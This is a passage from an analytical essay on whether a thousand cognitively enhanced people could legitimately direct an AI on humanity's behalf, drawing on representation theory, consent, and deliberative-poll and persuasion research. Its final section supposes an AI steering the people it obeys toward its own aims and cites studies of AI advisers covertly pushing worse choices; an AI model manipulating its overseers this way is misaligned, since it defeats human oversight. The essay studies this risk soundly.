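A delegate does what her constituents tell her, while a trustee follows her own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgement to their opinion.

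The thousand would be useless as delegates, because the AI can simply ask people what they already want. We would enhance people to get judgements that others wouldn't have reached, so any mandate has to make the thousand trustees. But Burke also expected a representative to stay in "unreserved communication" with his constituents, and he assumed that the nation had one interest. People's interests differ on permanent loyalties. One woman wants to make her marriage vow unbreakable, and her neighbour is afraid that employers will start demanding unbreakable vows from their staff.

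Pitkin thought both sides of this dispute were right. A representative has to act independently, yet the people she represents must in some sense be acting through her, so she can't be in serious and persistent conflict with them. On this view, the thousand would still be representing humanity if they reached an unpopular conclusion, explained it and persuaded people, but not if most people still opposed them ten years later.

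The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld (as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) thinks the contrast between delegates and trustees combines three separate questions: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement she relies on, and how much the threat of losing her post influences her. A designer can settle each one separately. The thousand enhanced people could aim at everyone's good and rely on their own judgement, and still be easy to dismiss.

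### Speaking for people who never chose them

People can also become representatives without authorization. Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that representation starts with a claim. Someone portrays a group in a certain way and presents herself as the right person to stand for it, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but much of the public didn't accept the portrayal. Saward thinks the people described can always answer back by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?"

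The thousand would be making such a claim if they told the AI that anyone who understood the question would agree with them. This is awkward to answer because they can take disagreement as a sign that the person hasn't understood.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* (2024) that an audience can make someone a group's spokesperson whether or not the group agrees, for example by treating what she says as the group's own statement or by relying on her to find out what the group wants. Booker T. Washington became a spokesman for Black Americans in this way. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin 2021) describes how Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced Washington to a mixed audience in Atlanta in 1895 as a representative of his race. Even his critic W. E. B. Du Bois recognised him as the spokesman of his race. Nobody had elected Washington, but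 he told the audience that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and he pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners.

The thousand's audience is the AI. If it treats their statements as humanity's, they represent humanity in practice, even if they are officially advisers. Salkin doesn't count this as authorization, and she argues that a spokesperson can make concessions for a group only with that group's authorization. The thousand therefore couldn't promise the AI that humanity will accept a permanent rule in exchange for something else, the way Washington promised that Black Americans would be patient.

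Salkin also sets a test for audiences. Before treating someone as a group's spokesperson, an audience must have concluded that:

1. it is reasonable to believe she has the knowledge the role requires;
2. she is willing to do it;
3. she has the group's authorization, or would have it;
4. there is no presumption against treating her this way, or the audience has good grounds to set it aside.

Surprisingly, the thousand enhanced people might lack the knowledge they need to speak for the unenhanced. They know what an altered mind is like, but they may be starting to forget what unaltered people want.

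The last condition could be even harder to meet. Salkin thinks that if a group's oppressors used to say its members couldn't govern themselves, there is a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for the group without deferring to it. An outsider can overcome the presumption only if the group has authorised her and she is actively in conversation with it. Many of the unenhanced belong to peoples whom colonial powers ruled on that excuse. They would have reason to object if an AI deferred to the thousand on the grounds that nobody else could follow the argument.

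Salkin gives informal representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups several duties, including consulting the people they speak for, being open with them and welcoming their criticism. These duties suit the thousand too, since the unenhanced would depend on them and have few means of controlling them. But consultation is very hard on this scale. About 40,000 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, rode the city's buses when organisers planned the 1950s boycott, and Salkin notes that the organisers consulted community leaders instead of every rider. Each of the thousand would have 8 million people to consult, which would take about 15 years at one minute each, without sleep. An AI could hold the conversations for them, but the thousand would then know the public mainly through the AI's summaries.

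Salkin thinks representatives who can't consult people beforehand have a stronger duty to let them object afterwards. She also wants representatives to train their own competitors and replacements from early on, because people can become dependent on a spokesperson who grows ever more confident in her own judgement. The thousand could do this by helping to set up a second group, enhanced by a different method and free to contradict them in front of the AI.

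### A vote beforehand

The obvious way to get real authorization is to hold a worldwide vote before anyone undergoes the procedure. The ballot could specify a subject, a term of office and a power, such as a ten-year veto over rules on lasting changes to the mind. A yes vote would give the enhanced considerable discretion because, in Salkin's account, representatives whom a group has authorized have more discretion than those who merely have an audience.

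Nobody has held such a vote, and some governments would ban it or rig the result. Even if a fair vote passed, most people would not have agreed. Suppose 5.6 billion of the world's 8 billion people are adults, 60% of them vote, and 60% of those vote yes. The thousand would have the agreement of about 2 billion people, a quarter of humanity.

People who lose a national election are also bound by the result, but they can try again in a few years, under institutions most of them accept. A woman who thinks that remaking the mind is a desecration would have to live, perhaps permanently, under rules written by people who had remade theirs. If Estlund is right that authority must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, outvoting her doesn't make their authority legitimate.

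### Delegation that people can withdraw

Each person could instead let the thousand speak for her and withdraw that permission whenever she liked. If 3 billion people gave permission and 1 billion later withdrew it, the thousand would speak for 2 billion, and the AI would weigh their views accordingly. They would be trustees only for the people who currently wanted them, and they would know every day how much support they had.

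Withdrawal can't undo anything permanent, though. If the thousand allow people to delete their capacity for jealousy, and half a million do it before the public turns against the idea, those people will still be unable to feel jealousy. The AI would have to wait, perhaps for a year, between announcing a permission and putting it into force, and drop the permission if support fell too far in the meantime.

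The AI also has to decide how to count the billions of people who have never heard of the thousand. If it assumes they have delegated their say until they object, most of the mandate will come from people who have said nothing. Salkin allows that a lack of dissent can be some evidence of support, but among oppressed people it is hard to tell support from fear of speaking. It seems safer to count only those who have said yes, although the mandate would then come mostly from people with good internet connections and an interest in the subject.

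### Ratifying each conclusion

In ratification, the unenhanced approve a particular conclusion after someone has explained it to them. Their approval licenses only that conclusion. The great advantage is that people don't have to trust the thousand's judgement in general, as long as they find the case for one rule good enough.

There is some evidence that explaining a conclusion helps people trust those who reached it. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, surveyed 2,992 people in Finland about a real panel of 33 citizens who had advised the government on climate policy. They randomly varied what each person read about who organised the panel, how it chose its members and whether it heard from experts. Some people also read one of the panel's recommendations and the reasons for it. Reading the recommendation raised average trust in the panel from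 about 5.2 to 5.6 on a 0–10 scale. The procedural details made no clear difference to overall trust.

That is a small gain on an easy case. The recommendation was to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising other prices, which is easy to explain and hard to object to. The thousand might need to explain to people who can't follow the last third of the argument why a rule that seems kind would be a disaster in forty years. Those people would either say no, in which case humanity loses some of what it enhanced the thousand to find, or say yes because they trust the thousand, which amounts to delegation.

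A busy AI might need hundreds of rulings a year, and nobody will study hundreds of explanations. A randomly chosen panel of unenhanced people could study them on everyone's behalf, but the panel would need authorization too. Ratification by the whole public probably has to be reserved for a few decisions that are permanent or affect nearly everybody.

### Consent that nobody has given

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would agree if she could. This appeal to hypothetical consent is persuasive because nobody can ask her and she may die if the surgeon waits. It could justify the enhanced minority in acting for others in a similar emergency, or on behalf of infants. It would not justify much more, since most of the unenhanced can be asked. If a conscious patient refuses an operation, the surgeon can't go ahead just because a better-informed version of her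 would have agreed.

Salkin's test allows for hypothetical consent, since it is satisfied if the group *would* authorise the spokesperson. But it is hard to say whether 8 billion people would do so. Their answer would depend on what they learned first, who told them and how long they had to argue about it.

An AI might be able to model each person and work out, rather than guess, whom she would trust if she knew more and thought better. This is how CEV could end up giving the thousand extra weight. This kind of consent would cover people no ballot could reach, and it could be specific. For example, a model of Fred might show that he would trust the thousand about the side effects of deleting jealousy but not about whether loyalty should be permanent.

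That would be useful evidence about whom the AI should consult. It is much weaker as authorization, however accurate the model is, because Fred takes no part in the extrapolation and can't refuse. If he says no, the AI can reply that the extrapolated Fred would say yes. He can ask Saward's question about who is telling him what he wants, but the AI will answer from the model he is disputing.

The AI could at least test its model in public. Before a vote to ratify a conclusion, it could publish a forecast of how people will vote once they have heard the case, so that anyone can compare the forecast with the result. A long run of accurate forecasts would be a reason to rely on extrapolation for people who can't be asked, but not a reason to stop asking everyone else.

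### How people react to decisions made by a panel

Of the groups researchers have studied, citizens' panels are the most like the thousand, because a few people consider a question on behalf of many who take no part. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between two imaginary panels, five times each. The panels varied in nine features. People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel if its decisions were binding than if it only gave advice, and 5.7 points more likely to choose one that included politicians than one made up only of citizens. They also preferred random selection to self-selection, which counts against an open call for volunteers.

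The 4.1-point gap is small, and the researchers say their results don't amount to a general rejection of binding panels. But even people who had taken part in a panel, or who distrusted politicians and trusted their fellow citizens, were only more open to binding decisions, not really in favour of them. The thousand would be asking for more trust than these panels do, and would have less in common with the people they were asking.

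The make-up of a citizens' panel matters a great deal to people who dislike the result. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), asked 1,308 people in Ireland whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each an imaginary decision that went against their view. Some read that parliament had decided alone, while others read that a citizens' panel, whose make-up varied, had first recommended the same outcome.

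| Panel | Effect on acceptance, compared with parliament alone |
|---|---|
| Closely mirrored the population | +0.17, about 0.6 of a standard deviation |
| Had 5 points too many people from the other side | +0.08 |
| Had 20 points too many people from the other side | −0.01, no detectable effect |
| Had 5 points too many graduates | +0.05, not clearly different from zero |
| Had 20 points too many graduates | +0.05 |

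The open call in the earlier example overrepresented supporters of lasting changes by 15 points, and the lottery followed by refusals overrepresented them by 27. The first figure is near the top of Germann's range and the second is above it. If people reacted to the thousand as they did to these panels, the majority who oppose lasting changes would be only slightly more willing to accept a permissive ruling than if the thousand had played no part. The thousand would also all be enhanced, unlike almost everyone else.

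People may also be annoyed if decision-makers consult a panel and then ignore it. Germann, Marien and Muradova tested this in another Irish experiment (*Scaling Up*, 2022), and Germann's later article reports that the legitimacy gained by consulting a panel can vanish when the authorities don't follow its advice. The public would probably prefer that the thousand only advise, but the AI could then lose support each time it overruled them, so it should publish its reasons when it does.

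All these experiments used ordinary citizens and ordinary policies in rich democracies. Cristina Lafont objects that binding panels require everyone else to defer blindly, and her objection applies more strongly to deferring to people with altered brains. The public will probably not like the thousand better than a panel of their neighbours.

### People who refuse because they distrust the project

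Public attitudes to enhancement are mixed. Most people in the research Dolan described were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits, but making that choice for their own children is very different from consenting to be ruled by other people's children. Attitudes to AI are cooler, at least in the United States, where the Pew survey found that few members of the public were optimistic about it.

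In November 2026 a related argument began over "handover", the idea that humanity should let a superintelligent AI direct its future. The writer Scott Alexander said he would rather let such an AI choose humanity's direction, once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asked where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Her question applies equally if the AI takes its direction from a thousand people.

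Making enhancement available to everyone might not settle it either. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a decent liberal state where genetic enhancement is safe, effective and affordable, but many people still refuse it because they distrust the authorities. The science is complicated, the government regulates it and a few large companies sell it. Some people also believe that human dignity lies in the genes. Bognar compares them with people who refused mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Over the generations, those who refuse enhancement fall behind and become an underclass, even though they could have accepted it.

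This thought experiment assumes distrust, so it can't show how many people would refuse. But it suggests that the enhanced could remain a distinct group long after the price came down. People who distrusted the clinic would presumably distrust its patients too, so the people least willing to authorise the thousand would also be the least likely to join them.

Bognar thinks refusing such enhancements is irrational, yet he still counts it as an autonomous choice. He argues that treating the refusers as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion. The refusers also keep their political rights, so turning down an enhancement does not hand one's vote to the people who accept it.

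His judgement that refusal is irrational depends on the enhancement being known to be safe and good for people. That would not yet be known when the first thousand were enhanced, so someone who hesitated to trust an untested change to the brain, or the judgement of people who had just had one, would not be resisting knowledge.

### Whether the volunteers can consent to the change

The volunteers must also consent, and it isn't obvious that they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also change what she most cares about. Falling in love for the first time is an example, and a deep enhancement of the mind could easily be another.

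The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) illustrates this difficulty with the choice of whether to become a vampire. You can ask vampires about it, but you can't know what it is like until you are one, and she doubts that you should make an irreversible decision based on what others tell you. Vampires who recommend it are judging it from a vampire's point of view. Similarly, when earlier patients say they are delighted with the procedure, a volunteer can't tell whether it gave them what they had wanted or changed what they want.

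Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally by comparing how good the two lives would be for them. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, summarizes Paul's answer as saying that one can choose rationally only by valuing the discovery itself, whether the new life turns out well or badly. Bykvist finds this surprising, since it seems that a person could have good reasons to refuse to become a vampire. For example, they could refuse because they think it wrong to live on human blood, without knowing what it tastes like. Villiger (2024) surveys many other replies to Paul.

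Even if Paul is right, the volunteers' consent would still have some value. People have children and join armies without knowing who they will become, and nobody treats their consent as void. A volunteer can understand and accept both the medical risks and the possibility that her values may change in ways no one can describe to her.

But if Paul is right that the best reason to volunteer is that one values discovering a new way of being, the procedure for choosing the thousand will attract people who value that. The AI would then ask them whether everyone should be free to remake their minds. This would be the same selection effect as before, and the most thoughtful volunteers would show it most strongly.

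A volunteer can also accept the risk only for herself. If the procedure leaves her indifferent to her family, she agreed to take that chance, and perhaps her family did too, but a farmer on another continent who will live under her rules did not. In a vote beforehand, he would be choosing a ruler whose values neither of them could foresee. It is easier for him to ratify a rule afterward, because his own mind hasn't changed and someone can describe the rule to him.

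### Whether the mandate lapses

Suppose humanity does vote for the thousand, knowing that 400 of them favour allowing lasting changes to the mind. The thousand undergo the procedure, and a year later 700 are in favour. The names are the same as on the ballot, but it is doubtful that they still have the mandate.

Elected representatives often change their minds. If a legislator who campaigned against nuclear power reads the evidence and votes for it, her constituents may be furious, but she keeps her seat until the next election. As a trustee, she is supposed to respond to evidence, and she can tell her constituents what persuaded her. They can read the same studies and decide whether they would have been persuaded too.

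It would be different if she had an operation and afterwards found that she no longer cared what happened to her town. Nobody argued her out of caring, so she has no argument to give her constituents. They would probably want a new election, even if she was now much better at economics.

A distinction drawn by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, helps explain the difference. Voters choose some representatives for their promises and others because they already share the voters' aims. Voters don't need to watch the second kind so closely, since those representatives will do the right thing for their own reasons. Their mandate depends on those reasons not changing, and Mansbridge expects both sides to keep talking to check whether they "remain mutually aligned". Enhancement could quickly remove the shared aims without the representative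 noticing.

The thousand can fairly reply that the public voted for them *because* they were going to change. Villagers who pay for a girl's medical training can't complain if she comes back disagreeing with them about medicine. But they could complain if she no longer cared whether they lived or died, because they paid for better judgement about how to keep them well and assumed she would still want to. Voters would presumably be authorising the thousand on similar terms, unless the ballot said otherwise.

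So the mandate should survive a change of belief that the thousand can explain, and lapse if the procedure has replaced the aims for which people chose them. These cases may be very hard to tell apart, and the thousand and the public are likely to disagree about which has happened. The thousand can't be the judges of whether their own mandate has lapsed, and an AI that already defers to them would not be a much better judge.

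A simpler rule is to let the mandate expire at the moment of enhancement, whatever effect the procedure has. The first vote would authorize the procedure and a period of advising. The enhanced thousand could get a veto or any stronger power only through a second vote, held after the public had watched them work for a year or two. Before the procedure, each volunteer could publish what she cares about most and which changes in her ought to disqualify her, so that voters could later compare her with that statement.

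This has drawbacks. The AI would have to wait for its answer, and volunteers who wanted to keep their places would have a reason to hide how much they had changed. The unenhanced also might not be able to tell whether the thousand had become wiser. But they could tell whether a volunteer had broken a promise, or could no longer explain herself to people she used to persuade.

If the enhancement is an AI assistant, the volunteer changes a little with each new version of the software, and each change may look too small to need a vote. No single day stands out as the time for the mandate to expire, so it should expire on a fixed date. The public should then compare her with the person they first voted for, rather than with who she was at the last renewal.

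## Measuring how far the enhanced have moved, and why

To compare an enhanced volunteer with the person the public voted for, the project needs a record of her views before the procedure. If it also keeps records on volunteers who never have the procedure, it can work out much of why the two groups disagree. Divergence is the gap between what the enhanced and the unenhanced want, whatever its cause.

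Suppose 40% of the public favours allowing lasting changes to the mind, and 75% of the enhanced do. Some of that 35-point gap may have existed before anyone was enhanced, because people who already liked the idea volunteered. The volunteers have also spent a year reading and arguing about a subject that most people never think about. They may now see implications that others miss, or they may want the world to suit people with altered minds now that they are such people. Their colleagues, or the AI they work with, may also have pushed them towards this view.

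An AI should respond to these causes differently. If a fact changed the volunteers' minds, the AI could tell everyone that fact, but it should ignore a change that it caused itself.

### A trial with three arms

The project recruits 3,000 volunteers, all willing to have the procedure, and asks each of them in private about lasting changes to the mind and many other subjects. A separate survey puts the same questions to a random sample of the public. The project then divides the volunteers by lot into three groups, or arms, of 1,000:

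- The first arm goes back to ordinary life.
- The second gets a year of paid time, reading, expert hearings and discussion, but no enhancement.
- The third gets the same year and the enhancement.

At the end, everyone answers the questions again. Because the project assigned people to the arms at random, the arms start out nearly alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Apart from chance, any later difference between them comes from how the project treated them.

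| Comparison | Support | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and the first arm | 40% and 55% | 15 points | Selection |
| The first arm and the second | 55% and 67% | 12 points | Information and time |
| The second arm and the third | 67% and 75% | 8 points | Everything enhancement adds |

The differences add up to the whole gap:

75 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (67 − 55) + (75 − 67) = 15 + 12 + 8 = 35

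The 15 points are the skew that Meng's formula gave for the open call. They are the largest part of the gap, and they did not come from anyone becoming wiser. If the project had compared its enhanced volunteers only with the public, it might have attributed all 35 points to enhancement, more than four times its real effect.

With 1,000 people in each arm, the margin of error on the 8-point effect of enhancement is about 4 points. If the project had divided 1,000 people among all three arms, the margin would be about 7 points, and the effect would be barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing each person's answer with her own earlier one narrows the margin, which is another reason to record views beforehand.

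The accuracy of the figures depends on how closely the second and third arms match. If the enhanced hold debates while the second arm only gets pamphlets, the 8 points will include the effect of debate. The project also has to count everyone in the arm they were assigned to. If 100 doubters back out before the operation and the project drops them from the results, the third arm will look keener than it is.

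The volunteers will also know whether they have been enhanced, and someone who believes she has become wiser may trust her first thoughts more. If the enhancement is a drug, the project could give part of the second arm a placebo, but a fake brain operation would be hard to justify.

#### When causes work together

How much of the change is credited to enhancement and how much to information depends on which is counted first. Suppose a fourth arm gets the enhancement but no new information, and ends at 58%. Enhancement then adds 3 points for people without the information and 8 for people with it. Information adds 12 points for ordinary volunteers and 17 for enhanced ones. The extra 5 points come from the combination, which makes sense, since better reasoning helps more when a person has more information to reason about.

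There is no correct way to divide those 5 points between the two causes, so the project should report them separately. The project might not be able to run the fourth arm, because a newly enhanced person is hard to stop from reading.

### Whether the public would move too

Everyone in the trial volunteered, so its results don't support adding the 12 points and the 8 points to the public's 40% and concluding that an informed, enhanced humanity would be 60% in favour.

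Information alone raised support by 12 points in the second arm, where 45% of people started out opposed. If no supporters switched the other way, about 27% of the opponents changed their minds. Among the public, 60% are opposed. If the same share of them changed their minds, support would rise by 16 points, to 56%. But if half of them, like the woman who thinks remaking the mind is a desecration, would not be moved by any amount of reading, and the rest changed their minds at the same rate, support would rise by only 8 points, to 48%. The trial's results are consistent with both cases, and in the second an informed public would still reject the proposal.

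The project can partly remedy this problem by offering the second arm's year of expert hearings, or a shorter version, to a random sample of the public, including people who would never accept brain surgery. It can't measure how enhancement would affect people who refuse it, so how they would think if enhanced will remain a guess for as long as they refuse.

### What deliberative polls have found

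Political scientists already run something close to the second arm, called a deliberative poll. James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss an issue with balanced briefings and competing experts, then survey them again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and the information.

The best-known American example is America in One Room, which gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed 47 proposals in groups of about 13, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republican support for cutting the number of refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the cut rose from 58% to 75%. Republican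 support for protecting immigrants who had arrived illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's answers hardly changed, so outside events can't explain the changes.

These shifts are much bigger than the 12 points in the example, and they happened in four days without anyone being enhanced. A project that skipped the second arm could easily mistake the effects of a good seminar for the effects of enhancement.

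Discussion seems to matter more than reading. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls tested the two separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe one such test around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then an airport expansion, while the other half discussed them in reverse order, so each half could serve as a control for the other. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, attributes most of the change on revenue sharing to the discussions. The effect on opinions about the airport was smaller, probably because people had already heard plenty about it. Most people have heard very little about permanent loyalties,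 so discussion could have a large effect on the volunteers.

Only 133 people took part in that experiment, out of 1,032 interviewed, so deliberative polls can have a selection effect too.

#### How long the change lasts

How far people appear to have moved can depend on when they are surveyed. Fishkin's team scored the Dallas participants' policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and surveyed them again ten months later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by the later survey. Across the issues, the lasting effects seemed to disappear once the team compared participants with the control group. The researchers suggest that memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news.

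If the second arm's 12-point gain faded as much as the immigration score did, its support would drop to about 58%. If the enhanced stayed at 75%, the effect of enhancement would appear to have grown from 8 points to 17. Both figures could be accurate for the dates they were measured. The enhanced might stay at 75% because they remember arguments that others forget, or because they still live among colleagues who agree with them. The project should survey every arm several times, including after the volunteers have gone home.

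#### Polls about AI

Researchers have recently used the method on questions closer to this one. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an earlier poll in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about particular uses.

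Samples of this size can detect a swing as large as the one on refugees, but they would not reliably detect the 8 points in the example. In a simple comparison of final answers, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the national groups and 18 for the Colorado groups.

### Estimating a fully informed public by regression

A deliberative poll is expensive, and only a few hundred people attend. "Enlightened preference" models estimate from an ordinary survey how a whole population would answer if everybody were well informed. The political scientist Larry Bartels introduced the approach in a 1996 article on American presidential elections, and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions about policy.

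The model assumes that a person's answer depends on her traits, on how much she knows, and on how the two combine:

Pr(*yᵢ* = 1) = *F*(*a* + *b* *Iᵢ* + *c* *Xᵢ* + *d* *Iᵢ* *Xᵢ*)

*yᵢ* is 1 if person *i* favours the proposal, *Iᵢ* is her level of information on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Xᵢ* stands for traits such as age, income and religion. *F* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A regression finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit the survey. The last term matters because information may move people's views in different directions. Learning how a tax works might make rich people like it less and poor people like it more.

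The researcher then sets everyone's information to 1, leaves their traits alone and averages the predictions over all *N* people:

enlightened support = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*a* + *b* + (*c* + *d*) *Xᵢ*)

Suppose half the population lives in cities and half in the country. Among well-informed people, 56% of city dwellers and 40% of country dwellers favour lasting changes. If four-fifths of the well-informed live in cities, about 53% of them are in favour, but only because city dwellers are overrepresented. If everyone were well informed, half would still live in the country, and support would be 48%, the average of 56% and 40%.

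Bartels studied the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that full information would have changed an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better. Althaus found that simulated informed opinion tended to be more liberal than actual opinion on many social questions and more conservative about the size of government.

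#### Criticisms of the models

The most serious problem is that the knowledge was not randomly assigned. People who know a lot about altering minds may have read about it because they already liked the idea, in which case their enthusiasm will appear in the model as an effect of information. Adjusting for age and income can't remove this selection effect, just as weighting couldn't remove it from the open call.

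Researchers also have to measure how informed people are. Bartels used survey interviewers' impressions of how much each respondent knew about politics, and others use short quizzes. But someone can know which party controls the Senate without knowing anything about the side effects of deleting jealousy. The political scientist Martin Gilens has shown that facts about a particular policy can change opinions even among people who are generally well informed.

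The method is least reliable for groups with few well-informed members, whose answers would be the most interesting. If only 2% of poor farmers score highly, the model uses their answers to predict what the rest would think if they knew as much, but those few may differ from the rest in other ways too. The model also changes everyone's knowledge while assuming that politicians, newspapers and neighbours behave as before, though they would presumably behave differently in a fully informed country.

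The model is also limited when applied to the thousand, because a survey of unenhanced people includes nobody who reasons like an enhanced person. It can estimate the 12 points but cannot estimate the 8. The model is still worth running because the survey covers people who would refuse both the procedure and the seminar. If the model and a deliberative poll both gave an estimate near 16 points for the effect of information on the public, the project would have much better grounds for expecting a majority.

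### Better reasoning or a new stake

The last 8 points combine the effects of greater ability, new interests and pressure. Their separate effects are harder to measure than their combined effect, because the procedure brings all three at once.

Failed procedures would help separate the effect of ability from the other effects of being enhanced. Suppose the enhancement doesn't improve the reasoning of 300 people in the third arm. They have still taken the risk, joined the group and perhaps come to think of themselves as enhanced. If 73% of them favour lasting changes, compared with 76% of those whose reasoning did improve, most of the 8 points can't be due to ability. This comparison is less reliable than one based on drawing lots, since people for whom the procedure fails may differ in other ways.

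The project can test for self-interest by randomly varying the question. It might ask half the enhanced about a law that applies from next year and the other half about an identical law that takes effect in 150 years. If 75% support the first and 66% support the second, some of them probably want the law for themselves or their friends. But they could have an honest reason for the difference, such as doubt about what technology will exist by then, so the second arm should answer both versions as well.

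Neither test would show whether a change that ability did cause is an improvement, which is a separate question.

### Testing for pressure from the group

People in a close group may come to agree because one of them had a good argument, or because disagreeing was unpleasant. The organisers of America in One Room tried to reduce the pressure to agree by never holding a vote. Participants gave their final opinions only in confidential questionnaires, and moderators hid their own views.

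The project could measure the pressure to conform by having half the discussion groups vote by a show of hands and the other half by secret ballot. If 75% vote yes openly and 66% do so in secret, about 9 points of the open vote are conformity. But a secret ballot won't reveal conformity in someone who has talked herself into believing what her friends believe.

*Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussions, looks for three warning signs: members' views become more alike, a group moves further towards the side it already favoured, or its more advantaged members pull the others towards their own views. A project can check for the first by dividing the thousand at random into 100 groups of ten. If 75% of people are in favour and nobody influences anybody, the groups' levels of support will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

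√(0.75 × 0.25/10) ≈ 0.137

or about 14 points. Suppose the real figure is 25 points, with some groups unanimous and others split. Members must then be influencing one another. The correlation *r* between two members of the same group follows from

0.25² = (0.75 × 0.25/10) × (1 + 9*r*)

which gives *r* ≈ 0.26. With that much correlation, a thousand people are only about as informative as 300 who had made up their minds separately.

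Good arguments can produce the same pattern, since one group may find a point that the others miss. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) develops a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to the selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments. To tell arguments from pressure, the project could write down the argument that seemed to persuade a unanimous group and show it to other groups without mentioning who had accepted it. If it doesn't persuade them, it probably wasn't what changed minds in the first group.

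This kind of test can't detect an influence that reaches every group equally. If all thousand people use the same AI, it could move them all by 8 points, and the variation between groups would still look normal.

### How the AI could steer the people it obeys

An AI that takes direction from a thousand people needs to win over only about 500 of them to choose its own instructions. It might do this deliberately, because it has aims of its own, or without any plan. An assistant that summarises the evidence has to decide what to include, and a small bias in those decisions would be repeated in every conversation.

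AI systems are already more persuasive than the best people researchers could find to compete with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 conversations about politics and charity. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 to competitors including world champion debaters, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations.

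The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

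Enhanced people might be harder to fool. Among ordinary participants, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller with those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew less (7.0 points). No one knows how much protection greater reasoning ability would give, and the AI may improve faster than the enhanced volunteers do.

#### Evidence that the danger is smaller

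Other results are more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

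In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world. One likely reason is that people outside experiments seldom have long conversations about policy with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, in which conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and participants had chosen to take part.

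The thousand wouldn't have this protection. Their job concerns lasting changes to the mind, so they would discuss the subject with the AI every day and at length. It would matter little that the effect of one conversation fades in ten months, because they would have another the next day. The stealth experiment is therefore weak evidence about them, whereas the 21-point effect of one open conversation is larger than the total that enhancement adds in the example.

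They may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more.

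#### Checks that would reveal it

Asking the volunteers whether the AI has manipulated them won't work. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI adviser about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences by as much as 38 points, yet between 76% and 87% of people called them helpful.

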